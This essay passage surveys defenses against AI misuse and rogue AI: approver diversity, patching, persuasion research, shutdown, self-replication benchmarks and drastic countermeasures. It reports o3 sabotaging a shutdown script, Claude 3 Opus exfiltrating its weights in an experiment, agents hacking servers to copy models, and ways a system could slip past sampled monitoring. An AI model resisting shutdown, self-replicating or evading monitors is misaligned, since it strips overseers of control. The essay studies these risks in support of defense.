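The calculation changes if one argument works on everyone. A forged emergency order might do this, as might apparent evidence that many people will die unless all five agree. Let *q* be the probability that the system has such an argument. If it doesn't, the five decide independently, and each is persuaded with probability *s*. To keep each person's overall chance of being persuaded at 30 percent, *s* must equal (0.3 − *q*) / (1 − *q*). The system then persuades all five with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*^5.

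| Chance of an argument that persuades everyone | All five agree | All ten agree, if the rule requires ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 0.0006% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each person is equally easy to persuade in every row. If their decisions are independent, going from five people to ten makes it about 400 times less likely that all of them are persuaded. But it barely helps if there is even a 1 percent chance of an argument that works on everyone. Organizations would therefore gain more from choosing approvers who differ from one another than from adding more of them. For example, one could inspect the site in person, another could confirm the order through a separate channel, and a third could work for a different employer.

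An attacker can also try many organizations. Across 100 groups of five, all independent, the chance that at least one group gives in is 1 − (1 − 0.00243)^100, or about 22 percent. That is a serious risk if any one group can release something catastrophic. The risk is much smaller if the first group to refuse warns the other 99, so the scheme works best when people report attempts quickly.

### Air gaps, time and the amount to protect

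Human attackers have already got past some of these safeguards. The computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant were protected by an air gap, meaning they had no network connection to the outside world. The Stuxnet worm still reached them, apparently on portable drives, and damaged about a thousand centrifuges. A person inside a shielded room can carry information out. Limiting a channel's speed may not help, since a leak of one bit per second would reveal a 256-bit key in just over four minutes.

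Vermeer and Heitzenrater concede that perfect containment may never exist. They aim to make an attack take more time, computing power or energy, and to give defenders more chances to notice it. Stuxnet is partly consistent with this, since it took a sophisticated operation, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and Iran replaced the damaged machines. But these added demands protect people only if the attacker can't easily meet them, and a superintelligence might do the same work quickly and with few resources.

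Engineers also have to test safeguards repeatedly, and hardening important infrastructure can take years. If AI systems improved rapidly in that time, the defenses might be able to stop only weaker attackers than the ones they faced. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect layers of defense to give people time to observe and adapt, but this works only if people can adapt faster than the attacker.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from another RAND project, describes an exercise about a large cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI system. Many participants thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it would have spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted better tools for analyzing AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before any crisis began.

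The hardest objection to answer is that there is too much to protect. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more have chemical plants, water systems, power stations and cars that software can steer. An AI system wouldn't have to defeat every safeguard, because killing 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, might frighten the rest into obeying. It might also invent a weapon that no existing safeguard addresses. Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe turning limits into working protocols as future work, and their essay doesn't estimate how much of the world would need those protocols.

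Their approach looks most promising for a small number of exceptionally dangerous facilities, such as nuclear command centers and laboratories that handle lethal pathogens. Relatively few people work there, and society already accepts slow and expensive procedures there. Safeguards at the target would also work regardless of who built or directed the AI system. They could stop either a criminal using an open-weight model or a system that had escaped its developer.

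### Whether only a superintelligence can stop another

While an AI system runs only on its developer's computers, everything it does to the outside world does have to pass through a common point, because it has to leave those computers. The developer can check the system's actions there before they take effect. In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows why checking a sample may not be enough. If the system needs five bad actions to escape and the developer checks one action in a thousand, there is a 99.5 percent chance (0.999^5) that all five go unchecked. If it needs a thousand bad actions, the developer has a 63 percent chance of checking at least one, but the system may finish before anyone responds.

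Checking every action would solve both problems if the checker could recognize the dangerous ones. Carlsmith doubts that people could do so with a superintelligence, because it might use strategies that no human would think of, and humans might not recognize some of them until it was too late. He also briefly discusses the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop one from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a position from which it could take over.

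If the hypothesis is true, defenders would need superintelligent guards, which could themselves take over if they cooperated with one another or with the system they were guarding. Carlsmith calls the hypothesis "worryingly plausible" but does not think it is obviously true. Somewhat less intelligent AI systems might succeed as guards through greater numbers or better knowledge of the computers they protect. People could help, and so could AI systems that answer questions without pursuing goals. He also mentions tools whose properties humans can verify and defenses with a large built-in advantage over attack.

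Respirators and one-time pads fit that description. Anyone with the right equipment can measure how many particles a mask lets in, and a mathematician can check Shannon's proof without trusting an AI system. Both show that intelligence alone does not defeat every defense, but each protects against only one kind of attack. The hypothesis is hardest to dismiss for a superintelligence that can choose among many kinds of attack.

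Carlsmith is quite pessimistic about relying on humans and fairly weak AI systems to block every path to takeover. He is relatively optimistic if developers have large numbers of AI systems that are better than humans at spotting takeover attempts and that the developers have good reason to trust. If developers cannot trust these systems, they could test them by planting fake attacks in the material they check, but a capable system might recognize the fakes and report only those.

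Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), thinks it is worth influencing which paths remain open to AI systems, even if some cannot be closed. For instance, defenders could make an escape take a thousand steps instead of five, or require help from several people instead of one. He treats such restrictions as a complement to giving AI systems safe motivations. Their quality therefore matters most when the work on motivations has partly failed and the system is looking for a way out that it has a good chance of completing.

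## Defending software and people against AI attacks

Software patches and training against manipulation are the defenses against AI attacks most like vaccines, because they prepare a target in advance. Patches have a long record of working when people install them. The evidence for training people is weaker and comes mostly from tests with human-written misinformation.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

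A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do things its owner never allowed, such as reading other people's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Getting rid of a vulnerability usually takes six steps:

1. Someone finds a suspected flaw.
2. A security researcher reproduces it to check that it is real and judge how serious it is.
3. The researcher privately tells the maintainers, the people who look after the program.
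4. The maintainers write a correction, called a patch, and test it.
5. They release the patch, and companies that build the program into their own products release updates too.
6. Users install it.

By convention, researchers wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Businesses often need much of that time to test the patch before installing it, because it can break working software. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that testing an update to an ordinary software package commonly takes two to six weeks. The security company Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and an installed fix.

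A software patch doesn't have to be manufactured, and a billion devices can download it within days. But it directly protects only the machines that install it. Patched computers can slow a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, just as vaccinated people can slow an outbreak for everyone else. However, they don't stop an attacker from directly targeting an unpatched machine.

Patches also have a drawback that vaccines don't. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong, so a patch helps attackers break into computers that haven't installed it yet. In The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), the security researcher Himanshu Anand claims that AI can turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes. If he is even roughly right, spending two weeks carefully testing a patch before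 installing it leaves computers exposed for nearly all of that time.

Slow patching caused harm even before AI played any part in attacks. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry worm later exploited. The worm struck 59 days after the release, infected more than 200,000 computers around the world and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts.

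### When more effort helps the defender

Better AI tools let attackers and defenders search for flaws more thoroughly. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who gains when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A small army can't guard a long border, so an invader with a few more troops finds a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, no gaps remain.

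In a simplified version for software, a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender fixes a share *u* of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The attacker can then use a given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *up*), and has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *up*))^10.

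| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw, if the defender fixes everything it finds | The same, if the defender fixes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 68% |

The middle column rises and falls as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. In the last column, the defender loses most of the late advantage even though only one known flaw in ten goes unfixed. Finding nearly every flaw therefore helps little if the defender can't fix them quickly. The model also assumes a fixed number of software flaws, but programmers add new ones every week.

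### Why publishing flaws works better for software

Security researchers generally favor publishing flaws eventually, because this pushes companies to fix them and teaches others to avoid the same mistake. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether this practice suits AI research. They argue that the answer depends on how much publication adds to what attackers could learn anyway, how well each side can use the information, and whether an effective remedy exists and can spread.

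A few lines of new code often remove a software flaw completely. But a published method for making a virus more dangerous can help an attacker long before anyone has a vaccine, and the human body can't be updated to remove the vulnerability. Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI resemble the biological case more than the software one. If someone publishes a technique for generating convincing fake videos, the weakness is in how people judge what they see, which can't be fixed quickly. They therefore warn AI researchers against simply copying the norms of computer security.

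### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. Partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

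Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part of defending software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Two months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 flaws found in two weeks with an older Claude model.

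Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and the email *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
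| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In the spring, maintainers fixed about one and a half of these flaws a day. Between May and November they fixed about three a day, but Anthropic reported around 21 a day, so the backlog tripled. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

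In May, Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still early in their 90 days. That explanation was weaker by November, when roughly 60 percent of the flaws reported by 22 May would still have had no known patch even if all 629 patches had gone to them. The patch count is too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

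Companies patch their own code faster than volunteers patch open-source software. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Their paid staff can change the code themselves instead of waiting for a volunteer to read a report, which suggests that more money and people could shrink the open-source backlog considerably.

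### How serious the flaws are

Security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while the flaws are unpatched, but it forces outsiders to rely on the company's own account.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. The flaws may be of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them before attackers could use them. VulnCheck also counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, far below the dashboard's 629. The ledger omits details until a disclosure period ends, which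 may explain part of the difference.

The share of false alarms depends on who judges the reports. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers reports that no person had checked, because human review had become the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test of this service in which professional testers found one invalid report among 97. Yet the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. A real bug can be harmless in the way people use a program, and the maintainers usually know that best. Reviewing each such report takes time they could spend on a dangerous one.

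### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI launched a similar program, Daybreak, in May 2026. OpenAI's models normally refuse many hacking requests, which also hinders people trying to defend their own systems. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced a specialized model for approved defenders that completed 95 percent of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5 percent for the general model it was built on. Special access therefore helps defenders a lot, but it would also help a criminal who stole an approved account, and OpenAI now requires individual users to log in with a physical security key.

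In mid-October OpenAI used a newer model to look for flaws in Linux, the operating system core inside Android phones and most cloud servers. Within 12 hours, AI agents had listed 2,308 possible flaws, and other agents reproduced 1,724 of them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents then exploited 948 distinct flaws that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would first need some access to the machine, which stolen passwords often provide.

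The run cost $1.21 million, or $1,279 per exploit. In July an earlier model had produced 166 such exploits for about $514,000, or roughly $3,100 each. Linux developers spent the three months in between fixing flaws, but the new model still produced more than five times as many exploits. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders are not yet close to having found nearly all the flaws.

After ten days, Linux maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws. OpenAI's agents had written a patch for every flaw, but a patch that maintainers will accept is harder to write than one that only stops a single exploit. IT之家's *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞* (2026) reports that some early patches missed variants of the same flaw or risked slowing the system down. OpenAI concluded that, for now, people should assume that a well-funded attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched system can take full control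 of it.

Maintainers show signs of catching up. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linux creator Linus Torvalds, who wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

### How quickly attack skills are growing

Early access gives defenders a head start only until attackers get comparable tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking skill partly by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of tasks models could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months. Their success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from about 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent.

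In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute found that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend in cyber capability. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps.

If a business takes three to five months to install a patch, an eight-month doubling time means attackers' tools may become a third to a half more capable by this measure before the known hole is closed. Installing patches sooner helps against every attacker, however fast AI progresses.

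### Proving that a program has no flaws

Patching removes flaws one at a time, while formal verification tries to rule out whole classes of them with a mathematical proof. Programmers first write a specification, an exact description of what the program must do. They then prove that the program meets it for all possible inputs, using software that checks every step of the proof. Testing can't do this because there are too many inputs to try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

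The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a small operating system core. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that its 8,700 lines of code behave exactly as specified. The project took about 20 person-years, including the development of its methods. Linux, by comparison, has more than 40 million lines. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce the labor of verification, and a simple program can check their proofs.

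The proof holds only if its assumptions do, as with the one-time pad. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a proof that a method for searching a sorted list was correct. The method finds the middle of the list by adding two positions and halving the sum. Bentley's proof assumed that numbers could be any size, but on a real computer the sum can grow too large to store and turn negative, which makes the program fail. The same error remained in Java's standard library for about nine years.

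Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such gaps in three verified systems that coordinate groups of computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the parts the proofs covered. The bugs were in specifications, verification tools and the places where verified code met ordinary code. Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploited the way processors guess their next instructions to extract secrets from programs that contained no error.

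Most software can be made much safer with a guarantee that takes less work than verification. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Languages such as Rust reject most code that could do this. Google reported in 2024 that such errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 percent in about five years, mainly because it wrote new code in safer languages. Verification makes most sense for small components on which everything else depends, such as the code that isolates one program from another. It can't prevent a caller from tricking an employee into giving up a password.

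### How persuasive AI systems are

Until recently, most experiments compared AI with ordinary people or with written messages. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) instead compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion on a questionnaire.

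*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that gives a better idea of how AI systems persuade. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers measured how much participants agreed with a statement on a 100-point scale and compared the results with a control group's. A model optimized for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

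Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Giving people many factual claims worked best, but the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, so even a small group with an open-weight model might build a very persuasive system.

These results don't show that an AI system could talk anyone into anything. Participants had agreed to take part, and changing your mind about a tax or giving a few pounds to charity is a small step. A technician ordered to disable a safety system has training, and has colleagues whose consent may be needed under multi-party authorization. But AI systems can now be more persuasive than experts, and security training has always been designed for human callers.

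### Psychological inoculation

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposing people to a weakened version of a misleading argument, along with a warning and a refutation, could build resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds immunity. Modern versions of this method often teach people to recognize general techniques, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, so that one treatment works against many messages.

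*Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos of this kind. In laboratory studies, the videos made people better at spotting manipulation. The researchers then ran them as YouTube advertisements and asked roughly 22,000 users a test question within a day. Viewers recognized manipulation techniques about 5 percent more often than people who hadn't seen the videos. The effect is small, but advertisements are cheap and can reach millions of people.

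The protection fades over time. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which players run their own fake-news operation. Its effect lasted at least three months in people who were tested regularly, but was no longer detectable after two months in people who were not. In five later experiments with more than 11,000 participants, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that texts and videos could protect people for a month, while the game's effect faded faster. The protection faded as people forgot what they had learned, and it lasted longer when booster sessions refreshed their memory.

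Some of the benefit of inoculation games may come from general suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed studies of the games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones. This might help an attacker, since people who distrust everything will also ignore a real emergency warning.

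Inoculation is also poorly suited to countering AI persuasion. It teaches people to notice emotional language and faulty logic, but the models in the 2025 experiment persuaded people mostly by making many plausible factual claims. Spotting a false claim requires knowledge of the subject, and someone talking with a fast, well-informed model rarely has time to look things up.

### A personal assistant as a defense

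A personal AI assistant could check a caller's claims against other sources during the conversation, or point out that a message asks for something unusual. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one of its partner banks stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after criminals took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Some experimental evidence supports setting one AI system against another. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they couldn't read. Two models that had read it argued for opposite answers. The human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. However, the debaters could quote passages that the system verified, and each question had a correct answer in the text. People who receive a request for money or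 a password seldom have a text that shows whether the request is genuine.

An assistant also brings new risks. It has to read the attacker's messages, and the attacker might take it over by hiding instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. The assistant would probably store its owner's passwords and details of their habits, so a hijacked one could do more damage than the scam it was supposed to catch. If millions of people used the same assistant, one successful trick would work on all of them. People might also stop judging for themselves and become open to persuasion by their own software instead of by strangers.

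The safest design would give the assistant little power. It could delay a payment or tell its owner to call the bank on a known number, but it could not send money itself. A rule to call back works even if the caller is extremely persuasive, as long as the person follows it. That makes it the closest equivalent to a respirator in this area, though people sometimes break the rule, just as they sometimes take off a respirator.

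### Defenses downstream of the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main protection against misuse should be defenses like these, which are downstream of the model, in the systems an attacker still has to get through after using it. Their main reason is that a model doesn't have the context of a request. The same polite email asking someone to open an attachment might be marketing or phishing. An email provider can see who sent the message and how many others received it, and a browser can block any fake website it links to.

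They also point out that defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers. Programmers once feared automated bug-finding tools, but these mostly improved security because companies ran them on their own software before release. Project Glasswing supports that argument for companies such as Mozilla and Cloudflare, but the unpatched open-source flaws show that defenders don't all benefit equally from a tool available to everyone.

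Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would make society more fragile, because many people would depend on a handful of models with the same weaknesses. They expect organizations to adopt AI over decades, which would leave time to strengthen defenses as problems appear.

Critics can object that this assumes attacks will be of familiar kinds. Email filters work well because providers have seen billions of unwanted messages. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI system that runs thousands of prolonged, individually planned deceptions at once, or that combines fraud with hacking and a physical attack. There may be no later checkpoint to stop such an attack, and the first attack could be so severe that learning from it would come too late.

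Some downstream defenses don't depend on knowing the attack in advance. Isolating important systems, limiting what each account can do and keeping offline backups reduce the damage from a flaw the defenders haven't discovered. These measures are old, and many organizations neglect them. They could protect against a wide range of new attacks, although an attacker who finds a flaw in the isolation can get past them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

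Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become and how soon. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out points on which Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. One is that AI able to replace people at nearly all intellectual work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Downstream defenses would still be worth having then, but society could no longer count on having decades to build them.

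## Shutting down AI systems as a last resort

If other defenses fail to stop a harmful AI system, people can still try to shut it down. The fourth premise of the argument that AI lacks a backstop is that people can't rely on shutdown once the system has spread. They can stop a system that runs only on its developer's computers, but a capable system with copies on thousands of machines around the world might survive every attempt to shut it down.

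### On the developer's own computers

A leading AI model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. The operators can stop the program, cancel the passwords and keys it uses, disconnect the servers from other networks or turn off their electricity. Data centers have batteries and generators in case the public grid fails, so to cut the power, operators must also disconnect those.

The off-switch must be somewhere the system can't reach. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models math problems to solve and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The script was an ordinary file on the same computer, so the model could edit it, but it could not have disabled a circuit breaker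 that way.

Deciding to stop a system can take longer than stopping it. OpenAI was slow to stop its agents in July 2026, even though they were part of an internal test, which can be interrupted with little disruption. Stopping a model that millions of customers depend on interrupts their work, which gives the developer a reason to wait for better evidence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures in advance.

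### Stolen and published copies

A developer's off-switch has no effect on copies elsewhere. Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized open-weight model, has weights that take up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in 16 minutes. Developers can slow a theft by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights, but once someone has a copy, they can make more.

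Running a stolen or downloaded model can also be cheap. A smaller Qwen model needs a single data-center chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A cloud company can close the customer's account, and the police can seize a criminal's server. Both need to find the copy first, and its owner can start another one from a backup. Arresting the owner may therefore do more good than deleting the copy, but an arrest doesn't help if the system is acting on its own.

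### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

A system that had escaped without human help would have to find its own computers. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting the weights out, setting up copies elsewhere and keeping them running. It tests these with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The five models in the original study could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat.

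The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid progress on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing many steps in a row undetected. A model with a 60 percent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. Models were also weakest at the later steps, setting up copies and keeping them running.

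The tests are better at ruling out a model's ability to replicate on its own than at proving it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several of the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an AI agent the address of a server with a security flaw. The agent had to break in, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto the server, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests. The last column below is recalculated from their counts and includes runs in which the model refused to take part.

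| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models' refusals offer little protection, because anyone who downloads a model can remove the training that makes it refuse. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own, so their results don't show that they could escape from their developers.

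In another experiment, the smaller Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine, and the three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

These targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single, easily exploited flaw and no defensive software, and each stored its login details where real servers rarely keep them. The agents also didn't have to search for targets. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

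A reproduction number, R, can describe the spread of such a system, as it does for a disease outbreak. If each copy attacks *n* suitable servers before someone removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability *s*, then R is *n* × *s*. For the number of copies to grow, each copy would have to attack 17 servers at a success rate of 6 percent, four at 33 percent, and two at 81 percent. Defenders can reduce *s* by patching servers and *n* by finding copies quickly. But one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite an industry estimate that organizations typically take ten days to detect an intruder.

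None of this matters unless a system also tries to replicate. As of late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had not seen any model do this spontaneously, but models have tried when researchers gave them a strong reason to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents about plans to make it comply with harmful requests, and then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials.

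Despite the rising success rates, the largest developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

### A nuclear pulse

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) starts from a worst case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. Vermeer looks for technical measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

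The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploding above the atmosphere produces a burst of radiation that creates an electric field on the ground. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimeter wire and destroy small components attached to it.

A larger bomb doesn't help much, because the field levels off at about that strength. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at three quarters of the peak or more would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

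Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and many electronic devices have some protection against voltage spikes. Large data centers, the main targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. The last relevant US tests took place in 1962, when an explosion over the Pacific put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometers away. Electronics have changed greatly since then, and a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space.

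The pulse might do more reliable damage to the electricity grid. That would weaken the AI system, but people would also lose the power, computers and telephones they needed to fight it. If the system had backups or shielded robots, it might recover first. The pulse would also look like a surprise attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable. If people knew which data centers mattered, they could cut the power to those instead.

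### Disconnecting the internet

The purpose of a worldwide internet shutdown would be to stop copies of the system from spreading and coordinating. One way to do this would be for the largest network operators to stop announcing the routes that data follows. The US government would have to gain control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.

The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, looks like a more accessible target. Twelve organizations run the servers at its top level, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But if those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other servers keep local copies of the records. An AI system could also save the numerical addresses and do without names, which exist for people's convenience.

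Physically cutting internet connections would be more thorough, but there are too many to cut them all. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites, connections within countries and companies' private cables would remain.

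Governments have shut down the internet within single countries. In January 2011 Egypt cut off almost all internet access for about five days by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for most of that time. A worldwide shutdown would need companies under many governments to comply, when those governments might not agree on what was happening.

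Even a complete shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and Vermeer points out that they would have to coordinate without the internet.

### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue system with other AI tools. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the system needs. The other, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the system and delete them.

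A hunter would need to be good at breaking into computers and adapting to a clever opponent, while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, since restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. But the defenders could run it in data centers they already control, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. This advantage might make up for the restrictions.

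Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, was a much simpler version of this. It removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but the traffic it created disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy. Its author had programmed it to delete itself after a few months. Building a similar limit into an AI tool could be dangerous during a crisis, because the rogue system might find this off-switch and use it to disable the tool. Vermeer therefore treats an off-switch in digital vermin as optional.

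He considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. The three options could also interfere with each other. An AI tool that spreads through the internet couldn't do so after an internet shutdown, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse might destroy the data centers it depends on.

### How much Vermeer's results show

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Vermeer also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because measures taken alone at short notice are risky and probably insufficient. Since people may have no effective response, Vermeer considers preventing such a crisis all the more important.

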